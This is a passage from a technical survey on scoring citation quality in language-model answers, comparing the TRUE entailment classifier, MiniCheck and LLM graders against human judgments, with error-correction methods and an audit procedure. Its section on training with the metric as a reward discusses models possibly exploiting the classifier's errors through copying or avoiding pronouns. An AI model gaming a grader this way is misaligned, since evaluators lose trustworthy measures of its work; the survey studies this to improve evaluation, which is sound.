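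MiniCheck is a stronger candidate to replace TRUE. Its developers used GPT-4 to write training examples in which a claim depends on several sentences of a document. In their 2024 tests, a version with 770 million parameters matched GPT-4's accuracy at about 1/400 of the cost. A larger version scored about 25 points higher than TRUE in balanced accuracy on unsplit WiCE sentences, although the two scores come from different experiments. MiniCheck still labels each claim as either supported or unsupported, so it doesn't remove the need for claim splitting or a third label.

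### Writing a prompt for a grader

Thakur and colleagues used a short prompt for the TREC 2024 track. They gave GPT-4o one sentence and one cited passage, and warned it that fluent text can contain small errors. They suggested putting "according to the citation" in front of the sentence, which is the AIS test in another form. GPT-4o then answered "Full Support", "Partial Support" or "No Support", with no explanation. They also tried giving it several passages at once, but thought it judged better with one at a time.

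This prompt contains neither the question nor the rest of the answer, so GPT-4o had no more context than TRUE for resolving a pronoun. One sentence in the track reads, "This relationship inspired her song 'Dear John'". The passage says that Taylor Swift wrote the song about her break-up with John Mayer. GPT-4o and the human judge both chose full support, although neither could tell which relationship the sentence meant. They probably assumed it was the one in the passage, which was correct here but won't always be.

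A longer prompt can supply the missing context. For example:

> You will see a question, an answer with one sentence marked, and the passages that this sentence cites. Judge only the marked sentence.
>
> Use the question and the rest of the answer to work out what the sentence means, including its pronouns, but not as evidence. Do not rely on your own knowledge of the subject.
>
> Choose one label:
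>
> - FULL: the passages back every claim in the sentence.
> - PARTIAL: the passages back at least one claim, but not all.
> - NONE: the passages back none of the claims.
> - UNCLEAR: the sentence has no clear meaning even in context.
>
> If a passage contradicts any claim, add CONTRADICTION after the label.

The evaluator runs this once for each sentence, with all its cited passages, to calculate recall, and once for each citation to calculate precision. Contradictions have a separate mark so that a sentence with the right drug but the wrong dose isn't confused with one that only lacks a source for the dose. "Unclear" is for sentences that fail the AIS definition regardless of what their source contains.

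The prompt has to define its labels, because other graders draw the lines elsewhere. Besides reserving "partially supported" for statements with more than half of their content backed, *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* has an unusual definition of full support. It requires support for "most information in the statement", but then limits the label to statements almost identical to part of the source. For a sentence with five facts and no contradictions, the labels would be:

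| Facts the source backs | TREC 2024 | *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* | *ConflictScore*, default prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Full | Full | Support |
| 4 | Partial | Full or partial | Support |
| 1 | Partial | None | Support |
| 0 | None | None | Irrelevant |

The last column comes from *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026), which measures whether an answer acknowledges that its sources disagree. Its grader is prompted to label each document as supporting a claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it, with partial support counted as support. On 100 examples, accuracy at detecting conflicts was 92% with this prompt and 93% with a stricter one that removed every reference to partial support.

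That difference comes from a single example. Both prompts found 60 of the 67 conflicts, and the partial-support prompt raised one false alarm among the 33 claims without a conflict. Many of the claims state one fact, such as "Brownsea Island is in Poole Harbour", so they can rarely be partly supported. The prompt's wording is likely to matter much more for the longer sentences in the TREC data, where GPT-4o chose "partial" for 36% of the pairs.

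### How closely graders match people

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison. It combined existing datasets into 17,816 examples, each labeled supported or unsupported. Even a GPT-3.5 model fine-tuned for the task reached only about 80% macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. Many of its errors involved subtle details, or information that the human annotators had seen and the model had not.

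Hu and colleagues tested 25 evaluators on four citation labels: full support, partial support, contradiction and irrelevance. Two were existing models built to check attribution, and the other 23 were language models with different prompts or training. Without fine-tuning, all of them had trouble telling the last three labels apart.

The evaluators also did worse when an answer depended on several citations. Hu and colleagues distinguish answers that collect independent facts from those that need a chain of facts, such as one source identifying a film's director and another giving the director's birthplace. The GPT models were weaker on chains and on facts that share an entity, while the open models were weaker on collections of independent facts. An average score can therefore hide a weakness on one kind of answer.

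The TREC study is more realistic because its sentences come from 45 submissions by competing teams. For 22 topics, the human judges didn't see GPT-4o's labels, and their own labels matched them for 56% of the pairs. Given how often each judge used each label, that is a kappa of about 0.33. For another 14 topics, the judges saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. Agreement was 72%, a kappa of about 0.57, but some of the increase may come from judges deferring to GPT-4o's label.

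Some disagreements were human mistakes. One item attributes Swift's break-up with Jake Gyllenhaal to an age gap and adds that her relationships with people closer to her age, such as Joe Jonas, were easier. The excerpt Thakur and colleagues print from the cited passage covers only Gyllenhaal. The human judge chose full support, but GPT-4o's choice of partial support looks like the better label.

To study such cases, the researchers had an independent person reassess 537 pairs. In one comparison, this person agreed more with GPT-4o (kappa of 0.27) than with the original human judge (0.07). Both values are low, so the result also shows how unstable three-level labels are.

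The two judges agreed more about whole systems. The Kendall correlation between their rankings of the submissions was above 0.79, which means they ordered at most about one pair of systems in ten differently. GPT-4o was therefore much more useful for ranking systems than for deciding whether to trust a particular citation.

*Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations* (Xing, Baldwin and Lau, 2024) compares language models directly with TRUE, which none of the results above does. Language models wrote explanations of why 100 political claims were true or false, citing numbered pieces of evidence. The researchers hid the citations to one piece of evidence and asked people to find the sentences that should cite it. They then gave the same task to TRUE, DeBERTa and several language models.

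The language models agreed with people much more than TRUE or DeBERTa did. Xing and colleagues attribute this to context, because the language models saw the whole explanation while the entailment models judged each sentence alone. The task may also have put the entailment models at a disadvantage, because a sentence can deserve a citation even if it adds a comment that the evidence doesn't contain, and an entailment model should reject that sentence. The experiment supports using language-model graders to find where a citation belongs, but it doesn't isolate the effect of pronouns.

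It also shows how much the scores depend on the grader. The researchers counted an explanation as fully attributed if the grader could match its sentences to their evidence well enough throughout. When different models graded the same explanations, which GPT-4 had written from evidence chosen by people, the share counted as fully attributed was 31% with GPT-4 as the grader, 66% with GPT-3.5 and 19% with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

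### Graders tested in 2026

Newer models vary less on simple claims. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues ran their conflict test on three models from different companies, using 2,293 examples. The F1 scores were 93.9% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 93.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 93.3% for GPT-5.4 mini. The researchers read 50 of Gemini's errors and traced 28 to wrong or outdated labels in the data. However, many of the conflicts were created artificially by swapping one answer for another, which is easier to detect than a missing detail in a long sentence.

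*Are Finer Citations Always Better?* tested Qwen3-Next-80B, a model with public weights, as a citation grader by comparing its judgments of 200 statements with the researchers' own. The model and the researchers agreed 82.5% of the time on whether the cited text supported the statement, with a kappa of 0.64. Agreement was 85.7% when the cited chunks had one or two sentences and 78.8% when they had 16 or 32. Longer sources seem to make the task harder for graders too, although the groups were small.

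The human labels in that check had only two levels, with partial support counted as no support, so the agreement figures don't show whether Qwen used its "partially supported" label correctly. The researchers also compared Qwen with GPT-4o on 600 statements and found a kappa of 0.71 for support, slightly higher than Qwen's agreement with people. Two language models can make the same mistakes, so agreement between them can't replace a human check.

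Neither of these 2026 tests included TRUE. How far today's models would beat it on the same citations is still unmeasured.

### CiteEval's wider test

Xu and colleagues argue that even a perfect entailment verdict would be a poor measure of citation quality, because a good citation has to do more than support its sentence. In their example, an answer about Newton's first law cites the script of a science fiction film. AutoAIS gives the citation a full score because the script supports the sentence, but a physics book or an encyclopedia article would be more credible and more useful to the reader.

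CiteEval therefore judges a citation against everything the system had available. This includes the user's question, the whole answer, and all the retrieved passages, cited or not. Human annotators worked through each answer in three steps:

1. They set aside statements that did not come from the retrieved passages.
2. They edited the citations of the remaining statements. They could delete one as misleading, redundant or worse than another source, or add one to supply missing evidence, a better source or more credibility.
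3. They rated the original citations from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (excellent).

Three annotators worked on each answer. Of the rated statements, 62.0% received a 5 and 10.3% a 1. Agreement on the ratings was good (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.774). The work cost $31.50 per answer, or $37,800 for all 1,200.

CiteEval-Auto automates the process with GPT-4o, which proposes edits and then rates the citations. A formula then gives a second rating, weighting each type of edit by how strongly it predicted the human ratings of 200 answers. Edits that add a missing source lower this rating more than edits that delete a redundant one. The final score combines the two ratings.

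The Pearson correlations with human ratings on the other 1,000 answers were:

| Metric | Judge | Single statements | Single statements, cited ones only | Whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAIS recall | T5 entailment model, as in ALCE | 0.409 | 0.227 | 0.223 |
| LQAC recall | GPT-4o | 0.607 | 0.329 | 0.526 |
| CiteEval-Auto | GPT-4o with fitted weights | 0.731 | 0.469 | 0.668 |

LQAC extends AutoAIS with a label for partial support and uses GPT-4o as the judge. On single statements, LQAC accounts for about 60% of the difference between AutoAIS and CiteEval-Auto, without considering whether a better source was available. Much of CiteEval-Auto's advantage may therefore come from a stronger judge with more labels. LQAC also gives full marks to statements that need no citation, so the judge isn't its only difference from AutoAIS.

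The correlations fall sharply when only cited statements are counted. Any metric can mark down a statement that lacks a needed citation, because this doesn't require reading a source. Judging the citations that are present is harder, and even CiteEval-Auto reaches a correlation of only 0.469 on cited statements.

A better judge doesn't make every scoring formula agree more closely with human ratings. LQAC used GPT-4o as its judge, but for whole answers its precision had a correlation of −0.043 with the human ratings, compared with 0.170 for AutoAIS precision.

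The comparison also favours CiteEval-Auto because GPT-4o used the same rating guidelines as the annotators, and the weights came from the same dataset. AutoAIS measures only support, so its low correlation partly reflects the difference between support and overall quality, and doesn't mean that the entailment verdicts were wrong.

### Sentences that mix sources with the model's knowledge

CiteEval has a clear rule for one kind of partial support. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a sentence says that a network hub repeats everything it receives, whereas a switch can identify and direct traffic. The cited passage covers the hub, but no retrieved passage covers the switch, so that part must come from the model's own knowledge.

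ALCE would score this sentence 0. CiteEval gives the citation some credit, but never the top rating, because the reader can't verify the whole sentence. Xu and colleagues add that removing the citation would make the supported half look unsupported.

Their solution is a citation numbered 0, which marks a fact as the model's own knowledge. An annotator or grader can add it as missing evidence and lower the rating. This distinguishes a poor choice of source from a fact that no retrieved source contains.

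### The case for the narrower test

The main advantage of entailment is that it tests only whether the passage supports the sentence. If TRUE outputs 0, anyone can read both and decide whether the verdict is right. A CiteEval rating of 3 is harder to interpret because, under the guidelines, it can mean either that a noticeable citation is missing or that several citations are unnecessary. A missing citation may leave the reader with an unsupported claim, while unnecessary ones mostly waste time.

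An evaluator can score support, redundancy and credibility separately, as Rashkin and colleagues suggest for source quality. Separate scores would show what changed between two versions of a system, which a single rating can hide.

The narrower test also needs less information. Commercial search engines usually show only the sources they cite, so an outside evaluator can test whether the cited page supports the sentence but not whether a better source was available.

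Another advantage of TRUE is that its weights are public and fixed, so a laboratory can rerun an old evaluation and should get nearly the same verdicts. A company can change or withdraw a commercial model, and the results from Xing and colleagues show how much a score can change with the grader. A language-model grader with public weights avoids most of this problem if the evaluator also publishes the prompt and settings.

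For an ordinary evaluation, cost is no longer a strong reason to prefer TRUE. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues list Claude Haiku 4.5 at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. At those rates, 10,000 checks with 500 input tokens each would cost about $5 if the model returned only a label, or about $20 if it first wrote 300 tokens of reasoning. Long documents and claim splitting would raise these costs.

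### Comparing the options

The entries marked "expected" follow from how each judge works and have no direct test behind them here.

| | TRUE | MiniCheck | Language-model grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About 14 pairs per second on one B200 processor (measured) | About 1/400 of GPT-4's cost in 2024 (measured) | About 10 seconds per claim, including all its documents, with Claude Haiku 4.5 (measured) |
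| Repeatability | High, with fixed weights (expected) | High, with fixed weights (expected) | High with public weights, lower with commercial models (expected) |
| Long sources | Far below human scores on one set of long documents (measured, but length was not the only difference) | May miss evidence if the document has to be split (expected) | Agreement with people fell from 86% to 79% with longer chunks for Qwen3 (measured) |
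| Partial support | No label, and a ROC AUC of 74% for partial against none (measured) | No label (by design) | Has a label, but GPT-4o matched just under half of the human "partial" labels (measured) |
| Pronouns | Can't use the rest of the answer unless it is added to the input (by design) | Same limit (expected) | Can resolve them if the prompt includes the whole answer (expected) |

TRUE with yes-or-no verdicts is still the right choice for comparing a new system with published ALCE scores. For a new evaluation that needs only yes or no, MiniCheck is worth trying first. A three-level grader that reads the whole answer suits evaluations where partial support or pronouns are common, provided the evaluator keeps the model version fixed and checks the "partial" label against human judgments.

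An evaluator can also run TRUE on every sentence and send those that score 0 to a language-model grader, which can pick out partial support and sentences that failed because of a pronoun. Rechecking only those sentences would bias the results upwards, because it corrects only the errors that lower the score. The grader should also check a random sample of the sentences that scored 1, so that the evaluator can estimate how many TRUE accepted by mistake.

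## Checking the scores against human judgments

People have to judge the same sentences against the same sources to show how often TRUE is wrong. Gao and colleagues did this when they introduced ALCE in 2023. ALCE's scores for whole systems came close to the human scores, but TRUE was wrong about one time in seven on whether a sentence was fully supported.

### ALCE's human evaluation

The researchers drew 100 questions from ASQA and 100 from ELI5 and took the answers of three systems: ChatGPT, Vicuna-13B (a smaller open model), and a system that had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall.

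For recall, annotators saw the question, one sentence and all the passages it cited, and decided whether the passages fully supported the sentence. For precision, they judged one citation at a time under ALCE's more generous rule for human judgments, which accepts partial support.

| Dataset | System | Recall, people | Recall, ALCE | Precision, people | Precision, ALCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
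| ASQA | ChatGPT | 74.7 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 74.4 |
| ASQA | ChatGPT, best of four | 79.3 | 83.9 | 81.9 | 80.8 |
| ASQA | Vicuna-13B | 51.6 | 50.3 | 51.5 | 50.1 |
| ELI5 | ChatGPT | 50.8 | 52.8 | 52.4 | 50.4 |
| ELI5 | ChatGPT, best of four | 59.7 | 63.0 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| ELI5 | Vicuna-13B | 13.4 | 13.6 | 19.2 | 18.1 |

For the two systems that didn't use the metric to choose answers, ALCE's recall was within 2.0 points of the recall from human judgments. It also ranked the three systems in the same order as people did. That is an easy test, because a random order of three systems would match one time in six and Vicuna was far behind the others.

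Annotators also rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. On ELI5, the three systems all averaged between 3.5 and 3.6, although their human-judged citation recall ranged from 13.4% to 59.7%, so helpfulness ratings can't replace checking the citations.

Agreement on individual verdicts was lower. ALCE matched the human label for 85.1% of sentences (kappa 0.698) and 77.6% of citations (kappa 0.525). People agreed with only 66.1% of its "irrelevant" labels for citations. Gao and colleagues don't report how often their annotators agreed with each other, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from classifier errors.

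### How averages can match when verdicts are wrong

The published figures are enough to reconstruct the errors in recall. ALCE caught 82.3% of the sentences that people found insufficiently supported, and 84.2% of the sentences it flagged did lack support. Combined with the accuracy of 85.1%, this implies that it wrongly flagged about 12.6% of the supported sentences. For every 1,000 sentences, the verdicts would be:

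| | Classifier accepts | Classifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People find full support | 481 | 69 | 550 |
| People don't find full support | 80 | 370 | 450 |
| Total | 561 | 439 | 1,000 |

Recall is 56.1% using the classifier's verdicts and 55.0% using human judgments. These figures are close because the classifier's 80 false acceptances nearly cancel its 69 false rejections, but those errors make 149 of its 1,000 verdicts wrong.

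This depends on the mix of sentences. With these error rates, the two kinds of error cancel when true recall is about 58%. The measured score is too high below that level and too low above it. A system with a true recall of 20% would score 32%, and one with 90% would score 80%, so a real difference of 70 points would shrink to 49.

### Larger gaps in other studies

ALCE's averages for precision were at most 2.2 points below the human ones. Golany and colleagues found a much wider gap of the same kind in their study of meeting transcripts. They tested four models on two sets of questions, one generated by a language model and then checked by people, and the other written by people.

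| Model | Generated questions, people | Generated questions, automatic | Human-written questions, people | Human-written questions, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongT5, fine-tuned | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| Gemini Ultra | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Gemini Pro, fine-tuned | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

Golany and colleagues give partial support as one reason the automatic and human scores differ, since their annotators accepted a citation if it backed any piece of information in the response. Reference answers in this dataset typically rest on two transcript passages about 350 words apart, so a single citation will often cover only part of an answer. The automatic scores also include responses that need no citation, which the human scores leave out.

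The gap also affects rankings. People gave Gemini Ultra the highest precision on the generated questions and Gemini Pro the highest on the human-written ones, but the automatic scores put the two models in the opposite order both times. Since these scores come from TrueTeacher, the size of the gap doesn't apply directly to TRUE.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared systems that cite while writing with systems that add citations to a finished draft. Two university library staff experienced in checking citations judged 100 answers for each combination of method and dataset. An answer passed only if its sources backed every claim. On average, 78% of answers passed when the system added citations afterwards and 69% when it cited while writing.

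The annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.873, which shows that trained people can apply a strict standard consistently, at least when the question is yes or no. The study's automatic scoring counts matches with a list of reference citations, so it doesn't test TRUE. A good source missing from the list counts as an error, even though an entailment model could accept it.

### Choosing answers with the metric

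When developers use a metric to choose among answers, they tend to pick some that the metric has wrongly scored too high. In ALCE's test on ASQA, keeping the highest-scoring of four answers raised citation recall by 8.6 points when scored automatically, but by only 4.6 when judged by humans. On ELI5, the gains were 10.2 and 8.9 points. Selection improved the citations, but the automatic score overstated the improvement, by nearly a factor of two on ASQA. The exact size of the overstatement is uncertain because the test covered 100 questions per dataset and ALCE published no confidence intervals.

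An extreme case shows why this happens. Suppose all four candidate answers consist of one unsupported sentence. With the error rates above, the classifier wrongly accepts each answer 17.7% of the time. If its errors are independent, it accepts at least one 54% of the time, and the system will then choose an accepted answer. In practice the errors are probably related, since the four answers will often repeat the same mistake in similar words.

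### Training with the metric as a reward

Over thousands of training examples, a model can adapt to the classifier. In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) first taught a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to imitate ChatGPT's cited answers. They then gave it 0.2 points for each supported sentence, each relevant citation and each expected piece of information, and subtracted 0.2 for each failure.

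They applied the rewards in two stages. In the first, the model wrote several continuations at each sentence, a search kept those with the highest rewards, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the best complete answers. The second stage was reinforcement learning, where they replaced TRUE with a smaller entailment model to save time. The final test used TRUE again:

| Dataset | Citation recall, before and after | Citation precision, before and after | Correctness, before and after |
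|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 74.8 → 77.8 | 68.0 → 76.3 | 35.6 → 40.1 |
| ELI5 | 49.7 → 60.9 | 45.7 → 60.2 | 12.0 → 11.5 |

Huang and colleagues used TRUE both to compute rewards in training and to score the test, so some of these gains could come from answers that exploit TRUE's errors. They didn't have people score recall before and after training, so the size of the real improvement is unknown.

The researchers read 30 answers from the trained model. The percentages they reported correspond to 19 citation errors. In 12 the model misinterpreted its sources, in 6 it added redundant citations, and in 1 it mixed up the passage numbers. In one answer, the model listed "Kiske" as a band that the singer Michael Kiske belonged to, although the cited passage described an album of that name.

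The researchers also noticed that answers became more "extractive", meaning that they copied more of the source's wording, but didn't measure how much. Copying is an obvious way to get a high score from an entailment model, as the near-perfect scores of ALCE's copied passages show. A copied sentence usually has support, so copying isn't necessarily a fault, but it can make an answer less useful if the model avoids combining or explaining sources.

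Rewarding citations alone can also make answers less complete. When Huang and colleagues removed the correctness reward from a version of the first stage, the model's score for finding the expected list items in QAMPARI fell from 17.5 to 12.6, and its citation recall didn't improve.

There is no evidence yet on whether such training makes models repeat nouns to avoid pronouns. It gives them an incentive to, because TRUE can miss support when a sentence begins with "He", but Huang and colleagues didn't count pronouns. In one of their examples, the trained model still referred back to earlier text, which can hide an error. It wrote that 34 former Purdue football players had received all-star recognition, then that "four of these players" were in the Pro Football Hall of Fame. The cited passage confirms that four Purdue players are in the Hall of Fame, but not that they are among the 34. A classifier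 that checks only the second sentence against the passage could easily accept it.

Developers who train with TRUE should therefore test with a different judge and have people rate answers from before and after training. Counting pronouns, repeated names and word sequences copied from the sources would show whether the writing changed along with the score.

### Correcting for the classifier's errors

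If the error rates are known, an evaluator can estimate what recall would have been with human judges. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let *p* be the measured recall, *a* the share of supported sentences that the classifier accepts, and *b* the share of unsupported sentences that it accepts:

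corrected recall = (*p* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

ALCE's figures give *a* = 0.874 and *b* = 0.177, so a perfect system would score about 87% and a system with no supported sentences would score about 18%. A measured recall of 60% corresponds to an actual recall of (0.60 − 0.177) / 0.697, or about 61%, and a measured recall of 85% corresponds to about 97%.

The formula works only if the error rates fit the system under test. ALCE's rates combine all the systems in its human evaluation, and they don't even fit those systems separately:

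| Dataset | System | ALCE | Corrected | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | ChatGPT | 75.3 | 82.7 | 74.7 |
| ASQA | ChatGPT, best of four | 83.9 | 95.0 | 79.3 |
| ASQA | Vicuna-13B | 50.3 | 46.8 | 51.6 |
| ELI5 | ChatGPT | 52.8 | 50.4 | 50.8 |
| ELI5 | ChatGPT, best of four | 63.0 | 65.0 | 59.7 |
| ELI5 | Vicuna-13B | 13.6 | −5.9 | 13.4 |

The correction makes five of the six scores worse. It would raise the measured recall for copied passages from 99.4% to 117%, which is impossible.

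Uncited sentences probably explain part of the problem. ALCE gives them 0 without running the classifier, so none can be wrongly accepted. If a weak system leaves many sentences uncited, its *b* will be much lower than 17.7%. Evaluators can avoid this by estimating the error rates on cited sentences only, correcting the score for those sentences, and adding the uncited ones back as zeros.

The classifier's error rates can also depend on how a system writes. Suppose two systems both have a true recall of 70%, and the classifier accepts 15% of the unsupported sentences from each. It accepts 90% of the supported sentences from the first system but only 80% from the second, which uses more pronouns. The measured scores are 67.5% and 60.5%. Correcting both scores with ALCE's error rates would widen this false difference from 7 points to 10.

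Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this outside citation scoring. The language model Mistral Large graded biology answers from two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened the gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. The difference *a* − *b*, known as Youden's *J*, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, which means the grader could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The correction divides by *J*, so a small *J* magnifies any mismatch in the error rates.

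Fiedler recommends estimating *J* separately for each system, with an interval, and not sharing error rates across systems if the values clearly differ. Similar values don't guarantee a good correction, since systems with nearly equal scores can still be ranked wrongly.

### Using a small set of human labels

A method called PPI++, which Fiedler also tested, starts from human labels for the system under evaluation and adjusts them with the automatic scores:

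estimate = human recall on the labelled sample + λ × (automatic recall on the other sentences − automatic recall on the labelled sample)

The weight λ depends on how closely the classifier follows the human labels. Suppose people judge 62% of the sentences in a labelled sample to be supported, and the classifier accepts 58% of that sample and 60% of the unlabelled sentences. With λ = 0.6, the estimate is 62 + 0.6 × (60 − 58), or 63.2%. If the classifier is no better than guessing, λ falls to about 0 and the estimate uses only the human labels.

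With ALCE's error rates and a true recall of about 61%, 200 human labels and 1,000 other automatic verdicts would give these approximate 95% margins, if the sentences are independent:

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±8 points |
| The 200 human labels alone | ±7 points |
| PPI++ | ±5 points |

The correction is no more precise here than ignoring the classifier. Running the classifier on more sentences would barely help, because most of the uncertainty comes from estimating its error rates with only 200 labels. The correction's main advantage is that an evaluator can reuse the error rates for new systems, as Lee and colleagues suggest, but this works only if the rates are stable. PPI++ doesn't require stable error rates, but it needs new labels for each system and can still be inaccurate. In Fiedler's biology test, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9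 points instead of 4.8.

### An audit procedure

An evaluator can combine these estimates with a diagnosis of the errors by auditing about 350 sentences from each system:

1. **Draw the sample.** Take 200 sentences at random for estimating the overall score and error rates. Add 50 with pronouns or other references to earlier text, 50 with several claims, and 50 with long sources. These extra groups show where the classifier fails, but they would distort the overall estimate if the evaluator simply added them to it.
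2. **Write and test the guidelines.** Define the four labels: full support, partial support, no support and "unclear". Xu and colleagues ran three rounds of pilot annotation before their main study to find ambiguities in their instructions.
3. **Have two people label every sentence.** They should see the question, the whole answer and the cited sources, but not the classifier's verdict or each other's labels. Report their agreement before a third person settles the differences.
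4. **Compare the labels with the classifier.** Count full support as 1 and everything else as 0. Report false acceptances and false rejections separately for the random sample and each extra group.
5. **Sort the disagreements by cause.** Test each suspected cause with a repair, as in the table below.
6. **Rerun the whole sample with the repairs.** A repair that fixes some verdicts can break others. Choose repairs on one half of the sample and measure their effect on the other half, since otherwise the audit becomes another target.
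7. **Calculate intervals.** Sentences from one answer often share sources and mistakes, so resample whole questions instead of single sentences. To compare two systems, resample the same questions for both.

| Suspected cause | Repair to test |
|---|---|
| The sentence refers to earlier text | Rewrite it to stand alone |
| The passage doesn't identify its subject | Add the title or surrounding text |
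| The sentence makes several claims | Check each claim separately |
| The source is long, or includes irrelevant passages | Use only the part with the evidence |
| The human label is wrong | Have another person reread the source |

If no repair changes the verdict, the evaluator should count it as an unexplained classifier error.

Human mistakes should have their own row. Thakur and colleagues found that judges sometimes overlooked evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage. One judge marked "no support" for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gives both ages. In other cases, judges chose full support for information missing from the passage, perhaps because they already knew it. The third person should also reread some of the sentences on which the classifier and the annotators agreed. Rereading only the disagreements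 would make the classifier look better, because it can remove apparent errors but can't uncover mistakes that the classifier and the annotators share.

Checking recall takes 700 judgments if two annotators each rate 350 sentences. This would take about 14 hours at 73 seconds per judgment, the time a practiced rater needed for a conversational reply in the study by Rashkin and colleagues. It would cost roughly $280 at $20 an hour, the average pay of ALCE's annotators. Long sources and separate judgments for each citation would add to the time and cost. If the classifier agrees with people on 85% of the random sample, the margin of error is about ±5 points. For a group of 50 sentences with 70% agreement, it is about ±13 points, which is precise enough to reveal a serious weakness but not to compare two similar repairs.

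### What to report

Two citation scores are comparable only if readers can tell that the same procedure produced them. A report should state:

- **The judge:** the exact model and version, the prompt if there is one, and whether the score uses verdicts or a probability with a cutoff.
- **The unit:** sentences or claims, the tool that split them, and any rewriting of pronouns.
- **The sources:** how many citations per sentence count, whether the judge sees them together or one at a time, whether titles are included, and what happens to inputs that are too long.
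- **The rules:** how precision treats partial support, how uncited sentences count, and which sentences need no source.
- **The average:** over answers, sentences or citations.
- **Use of the metric:** whether anyone used the same judge, or a related one, to train the system, choose its answers or tune its prompt.
- **The human check:** how many sentences people judged, which systems wrote them, how well the annotators agreed, and the rates of false acceptance and false rejection.
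- **Corrections and intervals:** the raw score next to any corrected one, the source of the error rates, and whether the interval includes uncertainty from the human labels as well as from the choice of questions.

Publishing each verdict with its sentence and sources lets other researchers recalculate the score under a different rule or run a newer judge on the same answers.
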